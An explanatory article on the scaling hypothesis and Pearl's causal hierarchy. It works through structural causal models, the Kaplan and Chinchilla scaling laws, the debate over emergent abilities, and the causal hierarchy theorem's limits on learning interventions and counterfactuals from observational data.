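# The scaling hypothesis and the limits of foundation models on interventions and counterfactuals

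## What are foundation models, and what do the three kinds of causal question ask?

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that neural networks gain new abilities as their data, parameters and computation grow. Causal reasoning is one of the disputed abilities. Supporters expect a large enough model to work out what would follow from an action, or what would have happened had events gone differently. Sceptics reply that a mathematical result, the causal hierarchy theorem, rules this out for any system that learns from observation alone, however much it observes. The sceptical case is older than today's language models. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018) argued that a system which optimises some property of observed data stays at the level of statistical association, whatever objective its designers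 choose.

The two sides draw on different fields, machine learning and causal inference, and each field has its own vocabulary.

### Foundation models

In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues introduced the term "foundation model" for any model that developers train on broad data and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished and serves as a common base for more specialised systems. Large language models are the main example, but the definition also covers models of images, speech or protein sequences.

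A neural network is, in effect, a very long formula containing adjustable numbers called parameters. The network turns its input (a piece of text, say) into a list of numbers, combines that list with the parameters through many layers of arithmetic, and produces an output. The parameters start out close to random, so the output is useless until training adjusts them. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the larger size came with an ability that GPT-3's developers had neither trained for nor anticipated: users could adapt the model to a new task by describing the task in the prompt.

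Most language models acquire their parameters through next-token prediction. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. The developers collect a large body of text, cut it into tokens and show the model one stretch at a time. For each position the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the training program compares this forecast with the token that really came next. Suppose the text runs "the barometer fell, and by evening there was a storm". If the model gave "storm" a probability of 0.25, its error at that position is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39; had it given 0.5, the error would have been about 0.69. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, … the total error is

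L = − Σₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

and the program nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers L, over and over, across billions of such positions. Nobody needs to label the text by hand, since the text itself supplies the right answer. Researchers call this self-supervised learning. Empirical formulas known as scaling laws describe how the error falls as parameters, data and computation increase.

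The body of text is fixed during this phase, which matters for causal questions because the model cannot try something out and record the result. Its predictions change only its parameters, not which sentence comes next in the text.

Developers usually then train the model further. In fine-tuning, they keep adjusting the parameters on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a person or a program scores them, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues judged in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) that the vast majority of a language model's learning took place before any of this further training, in the pass over fixed text. Their judgement predates reasoning models, which developers train,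 usually by reinforcement learning, to write out intermediate steps before answering.

### A model of a barometer and a storm

When the air pressure over a region drops, the mercury in a barometer falls, and a storm often follows soon after. Barometer readings therefore predict storms well, even though the barometer does not cause them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) takes the example from a 1969 work by Jeffrey and calls air pressure the confounding factor. A confounder is a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other.

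A structural causal model expresses such a system as a set of equations. By the formal definition in Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, it has four parts:

- a set V of variables whose values the model explains;
- a set U of background variables, whose values come from outside the model;
- a set F of functions, one for each variable in V, which computes that variable from its direct causes and its background factors;
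- a probability distribution P(U) over the background variables.

All the chance in the model sits in P(U). Once the background factors have their values, the equations settle everything else.

In the storm example, let A = 1 if the air pressure drops on a given day, B = 1 if the barometer falls, and S = 1 if a storm comes. The three background factors are independent. The figures are invented for illustration.

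- A ← 1 on 20% of days, and 0 otherwise.
- B ← A when the instrument works (95% of days), and B ← 1 − A when it misreads (5%).
- S ← A on days when storms follow the pressure (70%); S ← 1 on days when local heat brings a thunderstorm at any pressure (10%); S ← 0 on days when the air is too dry for a storm at any pressure (20%).

Each line uses an arrow instead of an equals sign because the mechanism it describes runs one way. For example, pressure determines the barometer reading, not the other way around.

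A causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, so these equations give B ← A → S. The lack of an arrow between B and S means that neither directly affects the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) points out that the graph contains strictly less information than the equations, since it shows which variables depend on which but not the form of the dependence.

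### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions about such a system into three levels, pictured as the rungs of a ladder. The lowest level, association, concerns how seeing one thing should change one's belief about another. The barometer question at this level is P(S = 1 | B = 1), the probability of a storm given that the barometer has fallen.

We can answer it by running the model over 1,000 typical days and counting. The pressure drops on 200 of them, and the barometer falls on 190 of those 200. It also falls on 40 of the 800 days when the pressure holds. Storms come on 80% of the low-pressure days and 10% of the others, so there are storms on 152 of the 190 days and 4 of the 40. That makes 156 of the 230 days with a falling barometer, or about 0.68. On days when the barometer does not fall, the same count gives about 0.11, so the barometer is a good predictor of storms.

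Intervention is the next rung. Suppose someone forces the barometer to read low every day. The notation do(B = 1) means that the value was set from outside the system, and P(S = 1 | do(B = 1)) is the probability of a storm under that action. To compute it, we replace the equation for B with B ← 1, leave every other equation and all the background probabilities unchanged, and count again. The barometer now reads low on all 1,000 days, but storms still come on 160 of the low-pressure days and 80 of the rest, so the probability is 240/1,000, or 0.24. The answer for do(B = 0) is the same, because forcing the barometer doesn't affect the weather.

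In the graph, replacing a variable's equation means removing the arrows into that variable. A randomised drug trial does this physically. A coin flip decides who takes the drug, so education and health insurance no longer influence that as they usually would. Not every way of changing a variable counts as an intervention, and the philosopher Woodward (2007) uses this same system of pressure, barometer and storm to explain why. If someone lowered the barometer's mercury by lowering the air pressure across the whole region, storms would follow, but the barometer would not have caused them.

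Seeing and doing sometimes give the same probability. In this model, P(S = 1 | A = 1) and P(S = 1 | do(A = 1)) are both 0.8 because nothing confounds pressure and storms.

Counterfactual questions, on the top rung, ask what would have happened in a case whose outcome is already known. For example, if the pressure dropped today, the barometer fell and a storm came, we can ask whether this storm would have come had the pressure stayed high. 1Cademy's *Evaluating Counterfactuals in Structural Causal Models* lists the three steps for computing the answer by their usual names, abduction, action and prediction.

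1. *Abduction.* Infer the background factors from what happened. The instrument must have worked. The air cannot have been too dry for a storm, since there was one. That leaves the days when storms follow the pressure and the days of local heat, in the ratio 70 to 10, so their probabilities are now 7/8 and 1/8.
2. *Action.* Replace the equation for A with A ← 0 and keep the others.
3. *Prediction.* Recompute, using the updated background factors. With the pressure high, a storm comes only if local heat was at work, which has probability 1/8.

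So the chance that this storm would have come anyway is 0.125. For a day chosen at random, the answer to the intervention question, P(S = 1 | do(A = 0)), is 0.10. The two differ because today's storm rules out dry air, which would have prevented any storm. The same procedure handles Papineau's (1978) counterfactual about rain, that the rain would have followed the pressure drop even if the barometer had not fallen. In the model, if we replace B's equation with B ← 0 and keep today's background factors, the storm is still certain.

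| Rung | Activity | An example from Pearl | The question about the storm | Answer in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Seeing | What does a symptom tell me about a disease? | P(S = 1 \| B = 1) | 0.68 |
| Intervention | Doing | If I take aspirin, will my headache go? | P(S = 1 \| do(B = 1)) | 0.24 |
| Counterfactual | Imagining | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? | Would this storm have come had the pressure stayed high? | 0.125 |

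Bareinboim and colleagues write all three computations as sums of P(u), the probability of a complete setting u of the background factors. The storm model has twelve such settings. The probability of an observation is the sum over every u for which the original equations produce it. For an intervention, the sum is over every u for which the altered equations produce the outcome. A counterfactual uses both sets of equations. Its probability is the sum over every u that yields the actual events under the original equations and the imagined outcome under the altered ones, divided by the probability of the actual events.

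### A drug that looks helpful

Forcing the barometer only removes an association, but an intervention can also reverse one, as in an example from Bareinboim and colleagues. In their model, a quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. Nearly all of the resistant patients have high blood pressure, and none of the others do. Physicians usually give a drug to anyone with high blood pressure. With the drug, all resistant patients survive and all the others die. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

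In the records, 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated patients. If we replace the physicians' rule with a constant, 25% survive when everyone takes the drug and 40% survive when nobody does, so the drug lowers average survival by 15 percentage points. The drug looks beneficial in the records because resistance is a confounder that affects treatment through the symptom. About three quarters of the treated patients were resistant, compared with one quarter of the population.

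The counterfactual question is whether the patients who went untreated and died would have lived had they taken the drug. The probability is 2.2%, far below the 25% for the population as a whole, because a patient who died untreated was very probably not resistant. Bareinboim and colleagues note that no experiment could sample this quantity directly, since nobody can revive the dead patients and treat them. They could compute it only because they had written the equations themselves. A researcher normally has data and at best a partial idea of the equations, and the dispute about scaling is over what a learner in that position can recover.

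### Where the ladder comes from

Bareinboim and colleagues trace the hierarchy to Pearl's 1995 paper in *Biometrika* and his 2000 book *Causality*, and they named it the Pearl Causal Hierarchy. The phrase "ladder of causation" became widely known through Pearl's 2018 book with Dana Mackenzie. Some of the methods are older. The biologist Sewall Wright built causal models in the 1920s, and econometricians represented interventions by altering equations from the 1940s on. In 1960, Strotz and Wold wrote of "wiping out" an equation. Pearl credited a 1991 lecture by Peter Spirtes in Uppsala, in which one slide showed how a causal diagram changes when someone manipulates a variable.

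In Pearl's ladder of causation, a model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer questions about interventions and associations, but the reverse does not hold. The causal hierarchy theorem states this claim formally. Structural models are one of several formalisms for causal questions, and statisticians often prefer potential outcomes, which assign each person one outcome per possible treatment. Switching formalisms does not remove the need for extra assumptions. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) compare three frameworks in *Causal Inference* and describe the subject as requiring assumptions beyond those of purely associational analysis.

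### Observational data and passive data

Observational data are records of a system that nobody intervened on. Passive data are data that a learner receives without acting, whether or not someone else intervened on the system.

A student who reads a weather station's log of barometer readings and storms has data that are both passive and observational. The student might also read a report that a technician forced the mercury down on fifty randomly chosen days and that storms came no more often than usual. The data in that report are still passive, because the student only reads them, but they are not observational, because the technician intervened.

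Writers on causation often use "passive" and "observational" interchangeably. Pearl states that nobody can infer the effects of interventions from "passive observations alone", however large the dataset, and Bareinboim and colleagues also call data on the association rung "passive observations". Both use the phrase to mean that nobody intervened. Lampinen and colleagues separate the two ideas, pointing out that the data in a scientific paper do not become observational because someone reads the paper instead of writing it. They add that the text on which developers train language models contains many accounts of interventions and their results, from journal articles to descriptions of how a programmer tracked down a bug.

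Whether data count as observational also depends on the system in question. Training text may report many experiments on barometers and drugs, and so carry information about interventions on them, even though nobody intervened on how people wrote the text. The system matters for reinforcement learning too, which Bareinboim and colleagues place on the intervention rung because the learner acts and sees what follows. When a language model receives a score for its answer about a storm, it has acted on the person or program that gives the score, not on the weather.

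## What does the scaling hypothesis claim, and how has it held up?

The belief that computing power matters more than clever design is older than the formulas that made it exact. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) drew it from seventy years of AI research, in which general methods that exploit computation had ended up ahead by a large margin. He argued that the cost of a unit of computation had fallen exponentially for decades, yet most researchers worked as if the computing power available to them were constant. It was nearly constant over a single project, so building in human knowledge looked like the only way to do better, but far more computation became available over a slightly longer period. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, a philosophy of science paper, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) write that chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision all followed this course.

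### From a lesson to a formula

Sutton's lesson has no number in it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues supplied some a year later, when *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reported on language models of between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, which they had trained on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The error on unseen text fell along a power law: each doubling of a resource multiplied the error by the same factor. For a model with N parameters and ample data, the law was

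L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076,

so doubling N multiplies the error by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. Halving the error this way would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters. The exponent for computation was 0.050, which means about a million times as much computation for the same halving. The shape of the network hardly mattered. Kaplan and colleagues could vary the ratio of width to depth forty-fold with little effect on the error. They saw no bend at the upper end of their range, though they noted that the curve must flatten before the error reaches zero.

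They also concluded from their fits that a developer with ten times the computation should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that GPT-3 and DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher both match that pattern, with only one or two training tokens per parameter.

The advice turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. They attributed the disagreement partly to how Kaplan and colleagues had scheduled training. The adjustments to a model's parameters shrink over a training run, and Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run. A model measured halfway through a long run performs worse than one whose schedule ends at that point,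 so their method underestimated how well models do when trained on less data. To test the new rule, Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla, which used the same computation as Gopher but had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. It beat Gopher on a large range of tests.

### The formula at work

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in one equation for the average error per token:

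L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Their fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

For Chinchilla, the parameter term is 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34, or about 0.083, and the data term is 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28, or about 0.163. Adding E gives a predicted loss of 1.94. If parameters and data both grow tenfold, the parameter term shrinks by a factor of 10^0.34 ≈ 2.19, to 0.038, and the data term by a factor of 10^0.28 ≈ 1.91, to 0.086. The predicted loss falls to 1.81.

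Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so this step requires a hundred times as much computation. It lowers the loss by about 6%, which is equivalent to raising the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the actual next token from 14.4% to 16.3%. Increasing only the parameters or only the text reduces the loss by less. With ten times the parameters and the same text, the loss would be 1.89, and even a model of unlimited size could not get below 1.85.

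E is the part of the error that no increase in N or D removes. It is the error of an ideal predictor, one that knows the true probability of every next token, and Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text. Earlier text doesn't fully determine what comes next. After "my sister's name is", for example, even a perfect predictor has to spread its probability over many names. Similarly, someone who knows the whole storm model can only give a storm a probability of 0.68 when the barometer falls, and will incur an average error of about 0.63 on such days.

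A language model whose loss reached the floor would get every conditional probability of its training text right. That would be perfect knowledge of the text on the association rung, but the formula does not cover interventions on the world that the text describes.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published chart, refitted the equation, and found that the published constants fit the data badly. Rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 had distorted the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also stopped too early, as a lead author on the original paper later confirmed. The original fit implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20. The new constants imply about 20 and a higher floor on the loss.

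| Constants | Model | Parameter term | Data term | E | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Chinchilla | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.69 | 1.94 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Ten times the parameters and data | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.69 | 1.81 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Chinchilla | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.817 | 1.97 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Ten times the parameters and data | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.817 | 1.89 |

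With either set of constants, the tenfold step removes half or slightly more of the error above the floor. But this is a long extrapolation from models with at most about 16 billion parameters, and Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight curvature towards the upper end that their power laws leave out.

### Why better prediction might bring new abilities

*The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay Gwern Branwen wrote in 2020 after OpenAI announced GPT-3, argues for expecting more from a hundredfold increase in cost than a 6% fall in error suggests. His "strong scaling hypothesis" holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data.

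Branwen argues from the order in which a model learns. A program that guesses characters at random needs 8 bits per character. Learning which letters and spaces are common lowers this to about 5, and learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense. People reach about 0.7. By that point, learning more about spelling and word association no longer improves predictions, and the remaining errors come from passages that require the reader to follow what is going on. In one of his examples, a model makes a causal mistake by expecting ice cream in a freezer to "melt", which increases its prediction error.

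Such mistakes add very little to the average loss because they are rare. A model that always picked the right pronoun for a named person would have a loss less than 0.02 bits per character lower than one that guessed. On this view, a small improvement in loss late in training may reflect a large gain in understanding, so average loss is a poor guide to what a model has just learned.

Branwen argues that memorisation, the obvious rival explanation, stops being the easiest solution as models and datasets grow. A small model with little data will memorise a table of sums because that is easier than learning the procedure for addition. But text from the whole internet contains too many sums for any table, so at some point addition becomes the simplest way to predict them all.

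Branwen himself had long found the argument hard to believe. It shows that a perfect predictor of text would need understanding, but not how much text or how large a model would be enough. The necessary text might not exist, or a model might keep absorbing surface facts indefinitely without gaining understanding. GPT-3's success changed his mind, although he knew of nobody who had predicted its abilities in numbers. He also said he did not know what larger models would learn.

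The argument has another gap, which matters for causal questions. Minimizing prediction error favors causal knowledge only where the next word depends on it and no simpler pattern predicts the word equally well. "Freeze" follows "ice cream in the freezer" in many sentences, so a model can predict it from co-occurrence without knowing what a freezer does. Pearl makes the more general objection that fitting observed data never gets a model past the association rung.

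### Weak and strong forms

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin separate two claims that people often make in one breath. In the weak form, a model's error on unseen data falls as a power law of the computation spent on training. In the strong form, new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as that error falls. (Branwen uses "weak scaling hypothesis" for something else, the view he attributes to DeepMind that researchers must first find the right algorithm for each part of a mind and can then scale each part.)

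The weak form is a claim about the shape of the curve, and it is easy to refute in principle. It would be false if the error stopped falling as computation grew. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin add that the exponent should lie between −0.1 and −0.35, but this requirement is too strict, since Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of only −0.05 for computation.

They also call the weak form uninteresting, because nobody outside the field would care about loss curves that had no connection with what models can do. They call the supposed connection the compression hypothesis. It holds that a model that predicts unseen data well must have compressed the regularities in its training data, and that the best compression is a simulation of whatever produced the data. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in 2023 that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality behind it.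 There is some evidence for this in small, closed worlds. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite work on a model that was given only the moves of Othello games and formed an internal representation of the board, which influenced its moves.

The strong form does worse in their analysis because it is partly a claim that new abilities appear unpredictably. Its defenders do not say which ability will appear, or at what model size, so they can always attribute a missing ability to the model still being too small. Cognitive scientists also describe human abilities as emergent, but they start from abilities that people are known to have and look for the mechanism.

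Language models' abilities are also hard to measure. Journalists reported that GPT-4 and Claude 3 had IQs of 150 and 100, respectively, but the models' results lacked the pattern of correlations that makes an IQ test informative about people. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that without a theory of what a language model's abilities are for, researchers cannot tell whether a human test measures the same thing in a machine.

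This criticism works against the strong form as people usually state it, but it does not rule out a testable version. A developer could predict in advance that a model trained with a given amount of computation would correctly answer 90% of a fixed set of intervention questions about systems that no training text describes, and that prediction could prove false. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend something similar when they ask machine-learning researchers to register their hypotheses and measures before an experiment. A single clear counterexample would refute the sceptics' claim that no amount of scale will produce this ability, although people would certainly argue over whether the example was clear.

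### Are the sudden jumps real?

Much of the early support for the strong form came from charts comparing models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from small models' results. Its examples included logical argument and understanding figures of speech, on which small models did little better than chance and large ones suddenly did well.

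Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the scoring had created many of the jumps. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently, it scores p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99, the score goes from 0.1% to 11%, 35% and 90%. A plot of the score shows a long flat stretch and then a steep climb, even though the model's accuracy on each token rose steadily. In the key experiment, as Rushing and Gomez-Lavin describe it, Schaeffer and his colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT models on arithmetic. When they scored the same task by how many tokens an answer had wrong, the jump disappeared. They could also create "emergent" abilities in image models by choosing a harsh enough measure.

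Later work has narrowed this conclusion without overturning it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, accepts that the choice of measure explains some of the reported cases, but also cites sharp transitions in continuous measures, in the error on single examples, and in models' internal representations. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports one such case, in which several continuous measures, including word length, changed abruptly at the same point.

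These transitions happen during the training of a single model. Wei and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes, and a sudden change during one training run does not show that ability jumps with size.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports experiments on Pythia, a family of small language models, using ten copies at each size that differed only in their random starting point. On a simple repetition task, some of the smallest models learned the pattern and others of the same size never did. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten copies succeeded. Larger models also tended to learn earlier. A model was counted as successful once the right token became its top choice. Because this measure is all-or-nothing, the experiment cannot settle whether learning was abrupt. But the differences between otherwise identical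 models are not an artefact of scoring, and they suggest that size changes the odds of acquiring an ability. They also give a reason to distrust any chart with one model at each size, since a lucky or unlucky start can look like a threshold.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out checks to make before claiming emergence: using a continuous score, separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompt, removing worked examples from it, and looking for internal changes that precede the visible jump in performance. Removing worked examples matters because some apparent abilities of large models are a combination of memory, knowledge of language and skill at inferring a task from examples. A model's score on causal questions could come from the same combination.

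If a smooth quantity lies beneath an apparent jump in ability, researchers can extend its curve to predict when the ability will appear, which would make the strong form of the hypothesis testable after all. The ability would still be just as new in practice, since a program with one wrong token may not run.

### What counts as scale

Until recently, scaling a language model meant enlarging its pretraining, the training on fixed text that the Hoffmann formula describes. Parameter count soon stopped being a good measure of scale even for pretraining. Training on 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but this ratio doesn't account for the cost of running the finished model. As *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, developers therefore often train a smaller model on far more text than the ratio recommends.

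Reasoning models added two ways to use more computation. Developers can run reinforcement learning after pretraining, and they can let the finished model write out more intermediate steps or make several attempts before it answers. In 2024 OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o1 improved steadily as either kind of computation increased.

Game-playing programs had shown the trade-off earlier. AlphaGo Zero could gain 120 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, either by doubling its model size and training or by doubling its search per move. This fits Sutton's lesson, which concerned general methods of both learning and search.

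The change has made model comparisons harder to interpret. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how much computation developers use, concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training computation than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier that year. If scale means total training computation, the progress from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 is not evidence for scaling, though it may be if scale includes answering time and the share of training devoted to reinforcement learning. For a fair test, researchers must specify beforehand which quantity will grow and keep the others fixed. Otherwise, defenders of the hypothesis can always switch to another kind of scale when one doesn't bring the expected improvement.

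The difference between pretraining and reinforcement learning matters for causal reasoning because a model learns to predict fixed text in pretraining, while in reinforcement learning it learns from the results of its own outputs. If a reasoning model answers causal questions well, that alone does not show that predicting fixed text was enough to teach it. A model with pretraining alone may also fail where one with reinforcement learning would succeed.

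### The record to late 2026

The evidence for the weak form spans many orders of magnitude. The most recent check that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite is OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, in which the model's loss continued the earlier trend. For later models, the public evidence comes mostly from tests of ability.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Epoch AI put GPT-4 (March 2023) at 125.8, GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) at 167. Progress on the hardest mathematics was faster. When the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The scores are not strictly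 comparable, because Epoch AI had replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43.

Progress did not stall soon after GPT-4. But these figures do not isolate the effect of scale, because training methods and data changed along with the amount of computation. They do not isolate causal reasoning either. A mathematics problem states its premises in full, so a model can solve it without working out which of two correlated things causes the other. Separate experiments have tested models of different sizes on intervention and counterfactual questions.

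### Defenders and doubters

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience at Stanford that betting against further scaling seemed "quite misguided". He has a stake in this view, because OpenAI's plans depend on it being right. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*, he argued mainly from scaling's track record, saying that researchers had been too confident about what scaling could not do and that the data still supported scaling. As evidence that language models can find new knowledge, he cited an OpenAI model that had disproved a mathematical conjecture. He granted that models seem "much worse than people" at very long tasks that call for a lot of judgement, and that models of the physical world matter for robotics.

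Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, disagrees about the method itself. "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," he said before he left Meta, as quoted in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. He wants systems that predict an abstract summary of what they see and hear, instead of every word or pixel, and that learn from the consequences of their actions. A robot running V-JEPA 2, a Meta model of this type, followed commands to move objects it had not seen before. LeCun also has a stake in the outcome through his new company, AMI Labs.

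Sutskever's doubts are harder to dismiss as partisan, because his own work did much to establish scaling. He now calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and says the field is back in an age of research now that computers are so big. This is compatible with his earlier claim about next-token prediction, since prediction may lead to some understanding but need too much compute to reach the rest.

The doubters' best evidence is that AI systems need far more experience than people to learn. Transformer compares a teenager, who can learn to drive in about 50 supervised hours, with Waymo's driving system, which has covered more than 200 million miles on roads and billions more in simulation. The comparison shows that the system learns inefficiently, but it doesn't show that scaling has a limit, and Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. Proponents of world models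 (systems that learn to predict how actions change their surroundings) suspect that language models are unreliable on long, multi-step tasks because they lack a good enough model of cause and effect.

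## What does the causal hierarchy theorem prove?

The causal hierarchy theorem concerns any learner using data from one rung of Pearl's ladder to answer questions on a higher one, whether that learner is a statistician with a spreadsheet or a neural network with a trillion parameters. The learner's computing power doesn't matter either. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that the ladder is independent of the hierarchies computer scientists use to rank problems by the time or memory they need.

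Two small examples illustrate most of the idea. Each is a pair of causal models that give the same probabilities on a lower rung of the hierarchy but different ones on a higher rung.

### Same observations, different effects

Let U be an unobserved fair coin flip. In one model, X = U and Y = U. In a second model, X = U and Y = X. Suppose U = 1 if a person has a health-conscious temperament, X = 1 if they take a certain supplement, and Y = 1 if they are in good health a year later. In the first model, temperament leads people both to take the supplement and to look after themselves, and the supplement has no effect. In the second, temperament determines only who takes the supplement, and the supplement determines who is in good health.

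Under both models, half the people have X = 1 and Y = 1, and the other half have X = 0 and Y = 0. Now suppose that everyone has to take the supplement. If Y = U, half of them will be healthy, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 1/2. If Y = X, all of them will be healthy, so the probability is 1. More records would not help to choose between the models, since both give every record the same probability.

Two variables can also be uncorrelated even though one affects the other. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, two hidden coins are flipped, and X = 1 when they match. Y = 1 if the first coin shows heads, or if X = 1 while the first shows tails and the second shows heads. Without intervention, the second condition is never met, because X = 1 only when the coins match, so X and Y are statistically independent in the observed data. But if someone sets X to 1, the second condition is met a quarter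 of the time, and the probability that Y = 1 rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

### Same experiments, different counterfactuals

In the other pair of models, one fair coin determines X and U is a separate fair coin. X = 1 now means that a patient received a treatment, and Y = 1 that the patient recovered. In one model, Y = U, so the treatment has no effect on recovery. In the other, Y = X xor U, which is 1 when X and U differ, so the treatment affects every patient. Those with U = 0 recover only if treated, and those with U = 1 recover only if untreated.

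Each of the four combinations of X and Y occurs a quarter of the time in both models, so observational data cannot distinguish them. Experiments cannot distinguish them either. In both models, half the patients recover if everyone receives the treatment and half recover if nobody does, so a randomised trial of any size would find no effect.

The two models disagree about whether a patient who took the treatment and recovered would have recovered without it. If Y = U, then U must have been 1, and the patient would have recovered anyway. If Y = X xor U, then U must have been 0, and the patient would not have recovered. The probability that the patient needed the treatment to recover is therefore 0 in the first model and 1 in the second. Bareinboim and colleagues discuss a nearly identical pair of models in which the patient took the treatment and died. In one model the patient would have died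 anyway, and in the other the treatment caused the death, a difference that would matter to a court.

| Model | Share with X = 1 and Y = 1 | P(Y = 1 \| do(X = 1)) | Chance that a person with X = 1, Y = 1 would have had Y = 0 under X = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = U, Y = U | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| X = U, Y = X | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| X a separate coin, Y = U | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| X a separate coin, Y = X xor U | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

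### The statement

Anyone can invent a pair of awkward models. The theorem shows that the awkwardness is normal.

The theorem's central notion is collapse. Let M* be the model that produces the data. A higher rung collapses to a lower one, relative to M*, if every structural causal model that agrees with M* on all lower-rung statements also agrees with it on all higher-rung statements. These models must have the same observed variables as M*, but their equations, graphs and hidden background factors can differ. If the intervention rung collapsed to the association rung, a learner could correctly compute the effect of every intervention from any such model that fitted the observations, even if the model had the wrong mechanism.

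The theorem is that for almost every M*, the answers on a lower rung do not determine all the answers on a higher one. Bareinboim and colleagues assume finitely many variables, each with finitely many values, and equations without cycles. They allow hidden confounders, which are background factors that affect several variables.

"Almost every" requires a way to measure collections of models, and no choice is obvious because two models can differ in endless irrelevant details. Bareinboim and colleagues group together all models that imply the same answer to every counterfactual question. Each group corresponds to a point in a bounded region of ordinary many-dimensional space, and the measure is volume (Lebesgue measure in the theorem). The points at which any collapse occurs have zero volume, just as a line has zero area. A point drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the region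 therefore has probability 0 of being one where a collapse occurs.

The smallest interesting case shows where the slack comes from. Suppose X comes before Y and both are binary. A person has one of two values of X when left alone, and one of four ways of responding to it:

- *always*: Y = 1 whatever X is;
- *never*: Y = 0 whatever X is;
- *helped*: Y = 1 only if X = 1;
- *harmed*: Y = 1 only if X = 0.

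That makes eight kinds of person. A group of models is described by the shares of these eight kinds, which add up to 1, so seven numbers are free. Observations give three independent equations for them and experiments on X give two more, so two numbers remain free however many people take part.

*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) states that in every model, not just almost every model, observations fail to determine all the effects of interventions. The counterfactual rung can collapse to the intervention rung, however, and the paper's example is a fully deterministic system. Each experiment in such a system has only one possible outcome, and those outcomes together determine the answer to every counterfactual question.

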